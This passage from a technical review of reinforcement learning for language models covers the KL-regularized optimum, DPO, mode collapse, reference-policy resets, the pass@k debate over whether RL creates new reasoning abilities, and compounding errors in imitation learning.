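$\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi=\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to describe training as moving the policy toward a "reward-tilted" target. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends it to multi-step tasks, where a policy's shortfall is $\beta$ times its expected total divergence from the optimal policy over the steps.

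### The optimum in the three-action example

With the original policy as the reference, the formula multiplies the probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to 1.

| β | A (reward 0.5) | B (reward 0.6) | C (reward 1.0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.534 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.545 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.776 |
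| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum scores 0.609 after the penalty. Always picking C scores 0.539, barely above the untrained policy's 0.534, because the penalty for raising C's probability from 1% to 100% cancels almost all of the gain in reward.

$Z$ cancels when one compares two outputs, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out:

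$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how much extra reward offsets a low starting probability. In the example, C becomes the most probable action once $\beta$ falls below about 0.118.

The natural policy gradient raises each option's logit at a rate equal to its reward, so after time $t$ without any penalty, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. This is the KL-regularized optimum for $\beta=1/t$, which is why C took the lead after about $1/0.118\approx8.5$ units of time. With exact updates and a separate logit for each option, stopping an unpenalized run early gives the same policy as training a penalized one to convergence.

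As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of every output with less than the highest reward falls to zero. The optimum becomes the reference policy conditioned on the highest-reward outputs, which keep their original ratios to one another. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 10% of the time and the only other correct answer 5% of the time, their probabilities in the limit are 67% and 33%. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) describes this limit as the original model with its incorrect answers filtered out.

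If $\beta$ is exactly zero, however, the ratio between the correct answers again depends on the training dynamics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore keeps a vanishingly small penalty in its analysis. Without it, the policy would collapse to the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior.

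Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no event, "this output is optimal", whose probability is $e^{r(y)}$ at $\beta=1$. No probability can exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. In the three-action example, subtracting 1 from every reward achieves this without changing $\pi^*$. At $\beta=0.1$, the event has a probability of 0.7% for A, 1.8% for B and 100% for C. If we drew actions from the reference policy and kept each one with that probability, we would keep about 2% of the draws. Among those, A, B and C would appear in the same proportions as under $\pi^*$, which are 0.24, 0.27 and 0.50.

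This procedure, which statisticians call rejection sampling, draws from $\pi^*$ by selecting among the outputs of a model whose parameters stay fixed. Training with a KL penalty aims at the same distribution through variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to criticize plain reward maximization. If one text has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward writes only that text. They call this distribution collapse and stress that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it. The blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model learned to repeat the word as often as possible, even though one mention earned the full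 reward.

They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that maximizing reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while a divergence-minimizing method that isn't reinforcement learning works about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. So they credit the penalty for the success of penalized reinforcement learning. Later practice makes this hard to accept for tasks with a checker. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that reasoning models have often been trained without the penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the published recipes for Moonshot's models from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy.

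Commenters on the blog post also questioned whether collapse is a fault. One argued that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, and that a developer who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly instead of keeping the model close to web text. On this view, the penalty is a temporary aid that keeps the model exploring and stops it from over-optimizing against its reward model. Another replied that if people can't give reliable feedback on hard questions, staying close to existing data protects against optimizing for bad feedback. The disagreement is largely about what the model is for, since someone who wants a decision-maker has less reason to value the original distribution than someone who wants a model of human text.

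### The value of exploration

The Bayesian reading belongs to a tradition that treats control as inference, which Levine surveys in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) that the usual version of this approach leaves out the learner's uncertainty, and therefore the value of reducing it.

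In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, and another either always gives +2 or always gives −2, with equal probability. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. A sensible learner tries the unknown action once. If the reward is −2, the learner has lost 3 compared with the safe choice, and if it is +2, the learner has found the best action without losing any reward. But the unknown action's expected reward is zero, so a policy proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with expected rewards in place of the true ones, almost never tries it. With 100 actions and $\beta=0.1$, the policy tries it about once in two million rounds. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes a similar criticism and says that the resulting "posteriors" can be arbitrarily poor.

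For a language model with a fixed checker, the formula for $\pi^*$ is still correct despite this objection, because it uses each output's actual reward, including the rewards of outputs that nobody has sampled. The objection applies to how training reaches $\pi^*$, since the model samples answers according to their current probability rather than what it could learn from them. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that inference-based methods do very well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. This is the case for questions that the starting model already answers correctly fairly often.

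When success is rare, $\pi^*$ is very hard to reach by sampling. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the reward is 1 or 0, $\pi^*$ at $\beta=0.05$ solves it 99.8% of the time, but the learner will hardly ever sample the correct answer it needs to learn from. Long tasks are difficult for the same reason when an agent gets no reward until it has made many good choices in a row. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy for a simpler bandit-like setting, an algorithm based on optimism, which means it estimates the rewards of uncertain options generously.

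### Direct preference optimization

If the optimum follows from the rewards, one can also work backwards and read off the rewards from the optimum. Solving the formula for $r$ gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to train on a fixed dataset of human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The unknown $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both answers and cancels. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, the loss for one comparison is

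$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

This is ordinary supervised learning that trains a classifier to predict which answer people prefer. In the three-action example, the assumption implies that people prefer C to A 62% of the time, C to B 60%, and B to A 52%. Given enough comparisons of all three pairs, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ has its lowest loss at the probabilities 0.24, 0.27 and 0.50 for A, B and C. This optimum doesn't depend on whether the current model, an older model or a person wrote the answers, or on how often each pair appears. Penalized on-policy training has the same optimum.

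This independence holds only under certain conditions. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so the starting point and the optimizer determine the probability of C. If every comparison of C with A favors C, no finite difference in reward fits the data perfectly, and minimizing the loss pushes the ratio of C's probability to A's toward infinity, however large $\beta$ is. Data from different sources may also lead to different reward estimates, and so to different optima.

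However, the reward function, the reference policy and $\beta$ determine $\pi^*$ before training starts. This supports the selection picture for outputs, because anyone who knows all three can compare the probabilities of two outputs under $\pi^*$ without following the training run. The conclusion applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model approaches $\pi^*$.

### Obstacles to reaching the optimum

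One obstacle is that the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, as Korbak and colleagues note. A language model writes one token at a time, and the optimal probability of each token is

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token and $y_{\le t}$ includes it. The second factor averages over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text. With right-or-wrong rewards and a small $\beta$, it is nearly proportional to the chance that the reference model would go on to answer correctly. At the start of a hard proof, a network would have to estimate this chance for every possible next word, which may require more computation than it can do before writing one token.

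Kruszewski and colleagues provide evidence that trained models do not reach such a target. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. All versions of their method had the same target, the original model with its incorrect proofs filtered out, but they measured the distance to it with different divergences. Versions whose divergence was close to the usual reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, succeeded most often on a single attempt. Those whose divergence was close to the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, solved more of the theorems within 256 attempts. Each of these divergences is zero only at the target, so all the versions would have behaved identically if training had reached it.

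The order of the two distributions matters in the penalty too. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in practice estimate the gradient of a forward penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, although its designers intended the reverse one. If every best output has nonzero probability under the reference policy, the optimum under a forward penalty is

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

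where $\Lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-action example with $\beta=0.1$, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.14, 0.07 and 0.79, compared with 0.24, 0.27 and 0.50 under the reverse penalty. An apparently minor detail of the code can thus change the target a good deal, although the new target is just as independent of the data.

### Mode collapse under a KL penalty

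Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few of the many good possibilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty rules it out, since $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every output that the reference policy can produce. But that probability can be extremely small, such as about $10^{-20}$ for action A in the example at $\beta=0.01$. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at $\beta=0.001$, a commonly used value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. In such cases, the optimum itself is collapsed, so perfect training would produce mode collapse.

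Equally rewarded answers should keep their original ratio at any $\beta$ above zero. To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. They varied the strength of the penalty, and all but one run ended up producing a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model favored. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain those runs, but not the ones that settled on 2, because $\pi^*$ never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely.

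The objective does little to prevent such drift. In the earlier example, the model's two correct answers have shares of 67% and 33% at the optimum. If training moves all the probability to the more common one, the penalized objective falls by $\beta\log(1/0.67)$, or about $0.4\beta$. At $\beta=0.001$, that is a drop of 0.0004 on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, so noise in the updates can easily outweigh it.

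Researchers disagree about the main cause of collapse. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a policy heavily for producing outputs that are improbable under the target but only mildly for ignoring some of the probable ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also point to it. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the target instead. They reply that the reverse KL divergence has this tendency only if the policy can't match the target, and that a flexible enough policy reaches the same distribution with either direction of the KL divergence. The Lean experiment supports the first explanation, at least for that model, since changing only the divergence changed the result. But the calculation for small $\beta$ shows that changing the divergence can't restore variety that the target lacks.

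A stronger penalty preserves more diversity but can make the model less likely to succeed. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model at values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3, and compared it with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On PantryPlan, a task where the original model was already diverse, the strongest penalty gave much greater diversity than rehearsal (0.93 against 0.56) and a slightly better chance of success within eight attempts (83% against 80%). On MathIR, the same penalty reduced that chance to 21%, against 82% for rehearsal.

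The formula helps explain this drawback. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the optimal model at $\beta=0.3$ has the reference model's odds of a correct answer multiplied by $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. If the reference model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, the optimal model would still succeed on only 2.7% of attempts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise concludes that the penalty helps when the reference model is capable and can hold back learning when that model is weak.

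Two proposals try to avoid this trade-off. GX-Chen and colleagues add $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to the reward of each good output $y$, where $z$ is the good output that is most likely under the reference policy. This gives all good outputs equal probability at the optimum. For example, a correct answer that is half as likely as $z$ under the reference policy gets a bonus of only 0.07 at $\beta=0.1$. With this change, many runs in the test with 1 and 2 produced both numbers about equally often. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead applies the penalty only to how the model divides probability among correct answers, so the model isn't penalized for abandoning wrong ones.

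### Changing penalties and reference resets

Some developers change $\beta$ during training, which changes the target. According to Lambert, the first team to apply RLHF to language models chose a desired KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to stay near it, so $\beta$ depended on how far earlier updates had moved the policy. More recent recipes mostly use a small fixed penalty or none. TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, omits the penalty because its developers found that a small one lowered reward, even though it made collapse less severe.

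The reference policy can also change. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in its reasoning run. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average as its reference, so the reference gradually follows the policy.

If each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset, the results are still predictable. Every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds the policy is

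$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single round with the penalty $\beta/k$. In the three-action example, five rounds at $\beta=0.5$ give the same probabilities as one round at $\beta=0.1$. Each reset therefore weakens the effective penalty, and with enough resets the policy approaches the original model conditioned on its highest-reward outputs.

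In practice, a training round ends before the policy reaches the optimum, and resetting the reference to the current policy then carries the policy's errors into the next target. Suppose the probability ratio between two equally correct answers drifts from 2:1 to 21:1 during the first round. With the original reference, the optimum would still have a ratio of 2:1, and the penalty would pull the policy weakly back toward it. After a reset, the optimum has a ratio of 21:1. Chance events in the first round can therefore give two runs different targets from the second round on, even if they have the same starting model, rewards and $\beta$.

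*KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) examines frequent resets in control theory, where a controller varies its actions randomly to learn how a system responds. If the current policy becomes the reference at every iteration, each iteration improves a different objective, and the random variation dies out. The paper proposes flattening the policy slightly before using it as the next reference, which keeps some of the variation.

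## Whether reinforcement learning selects existing behaviors or creates new ones

The optimal policy under a KL penalty only reweights the starting model's output probabilities according to reward. This suggests a stronger version of the selection picture, in which the starting model contains a fixed set of behaviors and reinforcement learning changes only how often each one appears. Researchers have built small models for which this is nearly true, but they disagree about whether it also describes the training of reasoning models.

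### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, and 375 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared once with the label "Distribution: A" and once with "Distribution: B". For each version, they prepared one reply by "Alice", who answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and one by "Bob", who does the reverse. Every reply began with the speaker's name. After supervised training on these 1,500 replies, the model opened as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time, whatever the label, and then answered or refused as that character would.

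They then applied reinforcement learning to 480 questions, all labeled A, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Bob gets no reward on these questions, and the probability of opening as Alice rose almost to 1. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions under the two labels were identical. When they trained on B instead, Bob came to dominate and accuracy on A fell to 0.

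If Alice's share doubled, accuracy on A should have doubled too. It rose less because the researchers measured accuracy by having the model always choose its most probable token, which magnifies small imbalances between the two names. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy on A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The original Gemma model scored 65.1% on the same test, so reinforcement learning had mostly recovered an ability the model had before. A third character who answered every question would have earned as much reward on A as Alice, but no more, and supervised training had made such replies very rare.

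### Fixed components with learnable weights

Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of component policies:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

Training changes only the weights $w_i$, which are a softmax of logits $z_i$, and not the components $\pi_i$. This is the three-action example again, but each action is now a whole policy, and its reward is $r_i$, the average reward of component $i$ on the training questions.

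As with single actions, the weight of every component with less than the highest $r_i$ goes to zero. The proof uses the quantities $v_i=e^{-z_i}$ from the analysis of equally rewarded answers. For a best component $j$ and a worse one $k$,

$$v_k(t)-v_j(t)=v_k(0)-v_j(0)+(r_j-r_k)\int_0^t\frac{ds}{Z(s)},\qquad Z=\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The difficult part is showing that the integral grows without limit. If it does, $v_k$ must go to infinity, since $v_j$ cannot fall below zero. Because $v_j$ never rises, the ratio $w_k/w_j=v_j/v_k$ then goes to zero.

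When all the training questions come from A, a component's performance on B does not affect its $r_i$. If Alice answers 60% of A questions correctly and Bob answers none, the equations predict that accuracy under ordinary sampling rises from 0.30 to 0.60 on A and falls from 0.30 to 0 on B.

A larger version has six labels and 20 policies, each of which answers questions with three of the labels and refuses the rest. After training on questions labeled A, D and F, the model almost always used the one policy that answers all three. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the other three. The equations also predict that, if all 20 policies start equally common, a policy that answers two of the three trained labels will become more common at first and less common later. Its average reward is about 0.4, compared with an initial average of 0.3 across all policies.

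The same basic pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. The pattern was less clear when the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions "deliberately simple" and found it hard to make them more realistic in several ways at once. They present these constructions as proof that such failures can happen, but don't claim that natural failures have the same cause. The separate policies came from the supervised data, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary models are mixtures of this kind.

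### Choosing and improving a strategy

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested a case where the better strategy depends on the question. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic on 11 numbers with scrambled names. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could reason forward from the start or backward from the result. In supervised training, they gave one version only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and a third a random mix.

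The forward-only, backward-only and mixed models all solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to problems with six to nine steps. Accuracy on these leveled off at about 60% for the forward-only model and 50% for the backward-only model, but reached at least 95% for the mixed model. The mixed model had learned to use forward reasoning when the problem gave the starting number and backward reasoning when it did not.

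Most of the mixed model's gain came from this choice, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge. But the strategies also became more reliable on the longer problems, which could not happen if they were fixed components of a mixture. So even in this case, the starting model determined which kinds of reasoning were available but not how well each one worked.

### Pass@k and the reach of the base model

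For ordinary reasoning models, nobody has a list of the strategies present before training. Researchers instead ask which problems the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, can solve if it gets many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, averaged over a set of problems. To estimate it for one problem, they sample $n\ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

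which is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one.

A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower at larger $k$. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. The trained model leads on pass@1 by 54% to 5%, but the base model leads on pass@100 by 99% to 60%.

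Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the pass@k curves of base and trained models cross in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a competition test, a trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that current methods make models more efficient at finding known solutions but don't give them new ways to reason. Distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's answers, raised the whole pass@k curve.

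A model can also reach a correct number by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trend was the same on programming tasks, which are hard to pass by guessing. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025) dispute their conclusion, arguing that a reward for correct answers also encourages correct reasoning.

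Yue and colleagues' evidence that the reasoning itself was already in the base model is weaker. They found that the base model predicted the trained model's answers, token by token, about as well as it predicted the more predictable of its own answers, but they made this comparison on only two problems. A text can also be predictable token by token and still have a tiny total probability. If a model gives each token of a 5,000-token text an average probability of 1/1.2, the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-396}$. Most long answers that the base model writes are similarly improbable, so we can't use the probability of one particular text to judge whether the line of reasoning behind it is new.

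### Longer training and more attempts

The main counterexample became ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. Its developers argued that base models catch up only in fields in which they were already heavily trained, and that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities elsewhere. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared two ProRL models with their starting model on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts on some.

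The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed on 175 questions that the starting model had solved at least once. Results varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

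In such counts, "never solved" means only that the success rate was probably low. If a model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could be as high as about 0.04%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Some of the gains and losses may therefore be due to chance, though chance alone doesn't easily explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested two newer models on 120 AIME competition problems. They also built a hybrid in which the base model generates the answer, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differ. For the smaller model, they differed at about 4% of tokens.

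| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The base models again caught up at 256 attempts, but the hybrids solved more problems than either parent. Training had evidently produced useful choices that the trained model's own pass@256 did not reflect, perhaps because the model's answers had become less varied.

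Some of those choices were simple. Forcing the 4-billion-parameter base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced 35% of the gain in pass@1. But the later choices mattered more, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule cut pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%.

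For the 4-billion-parameter model, the hybrid's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. Zhang and colleagues caution that a limited number of attempts cannot reveal every line of reasoning a model can produce.

### Zero probability and very small probability

Much of the dispute is about what it means for the base model to already contain an answer. Three claims about this are easy to confuse, but they have different implications for the idea that reinforcement learning selects from a fixed set of candidates.

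Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an output with zero probability, because the learner never samples it. Rad and colleagues draw this conclusion from their equations, in which a line of reasoning that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If language models gave some outputs zero probability, training could only choose among the outputs that the starting model could already produce.

A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives some probability to every text within its length limit. The set of possible outputs, called the model's support, is fixed, but it depends only on the vocabulary and the length limit, not on the model's abilities. A weak model from 2019 and a current one with the same vocabulary and limit would have identical supports. The claim that "the answer was already in the base model's support" is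 therefore true of every answer, which makes it uninformative.

The sampling procedure can still reduce a text's probability to zero. At each step, Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had a probability of 95%. Their pass@k figures therefore describe the model combined with this rule, which makes many texts impossible. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Their argument relies on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts, so it is about solutions likely enough to appear in that many samples.

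Over many small training steps, an answer that was once too rare to sample can become common. Because outputs share parameters, rewarding answers the model can already produce may raise the probability of answers it has never produced. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give an example in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots by their colored tape, and invented a programming notation for the solutions so that no model could have seen it before. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

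Sun and colleagues first rewarded only complete solutions, but the model did not improve because every attempt failed. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of attempts were complete solutions. At that rate, with 768 attempts per training step, a complete solution would appear at most once every 13 steps on average. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all the test puzzles.

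*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model's limits have moved if it solves previously unsolved problems within the same large number of attempts, and would therefore count solving them as a new ability.

The puzzle experiment also shows that the programs the model had a realistic chance of producing depended on the path of training. The same starting model mastered the puzzles if it first received partial credit and learned nothing otherwise, even though the possible programs and the tests were the same in both cases.

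### Combining skills

Improving separate skills can also bring a difficult task within reach. If a problem takes ten independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in complex reasoning this way, by making the model more reliable at simpler tasks that the base model can already do.

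Several experiments support this view when training includes combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, training on pairs raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also helps models apply several text-editing functions in a row. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve games with more numbers than those in training and to build expressions with new structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

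Training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed on problems that required both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a qualitatively new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that learning transfers better from combined tasks to individual skills than the other way around.

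A model may also produce the right combinations too rarely for reinforcement learning to start improving it. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four text-editing functions in a row. Accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. Supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 50%. The two stages together used half as much training data as the direct run.

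These results show where the description of Alice and Bob stops applying. A mixture with fixed components uses one component per answer, so changing the mixture weights cannot produce an answer that applies one component's skill to another's output. Models that learn to chain two problems and then solve chains of three have gained a behavior that later training can build on. Which component behaviors are common enough to be rewarded therefore depends on what the model has already learned.

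## From offline to fully on-policy training

Training can only build on behavior that appears in the data. Developers can supply that data from a fixed dataset, from fresh rollouts, or in other ways. These methods differ in who produced the data and how stale it is.

| Method | Who writes the training text | How stale it is |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of fixed demonstrations | People or another model | Never refreshed |
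| Offline reinforcement learning | People or any earlier policy | Never refreshed |
| Offline preference training, such as DPO | Usually other or older models | Never refreshed |
| Rounds of self-training on filtered outputs | The learner, at the start of each round | Up to a whole round of updates |
| Replay buffer | Earlier versions of the learner, sometimes other models | A mixture of old and new |
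| Asynchronous training | Recent versions of the learner | Usually a few updates |
| On-policy distillation | The learner, while a teacher grades each token | Few updates or none |
| Strict on-policy training | The current learner | None |

Attarian, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering*, treat the two questions separately in experiments with robot arms. One of their datasets is both fixed and on-policy. They ran the starting policy until it had produced at least 500 successes and 1,000 failures per task, then trained on those recordings without collecting more. If training changes the policy itself, such data is on-policy only for the first update.

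### Compounding errors

A program that learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver is trained only on examples from the middle of the lane. If it drifts toward the edge, it is in a situation the recordings didn't cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake that takes it even further from its training data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a bound on the damage from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's chance of deviating from the expert in situations that the expert visits, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost $C$ then satisfies

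$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert. The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it. If the learner errs once in 10,000 steps and a run has 1,000 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. A learner that never recovered from its first mistake would get about 48 steps wrong on average.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example that resembles text generation. A program predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before, and is wrong 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous symbol. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 symbols when the program continues from its own output. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for language models that learn from a teacher's text.

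Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with the expert's own runs. The learner then acts, and the expert supplies the correct action for every situation that the learner reached. The algorithm adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats. If the learner's error rate in the situations that it visits itself is $\varepsilon$, then

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_E)+uT\varepsilon$$

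where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u=1$, the extra cost in the driving example is at most 0.1 instead of 100, provided that the error rate is still one in 10,000. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger comes close to the linear bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

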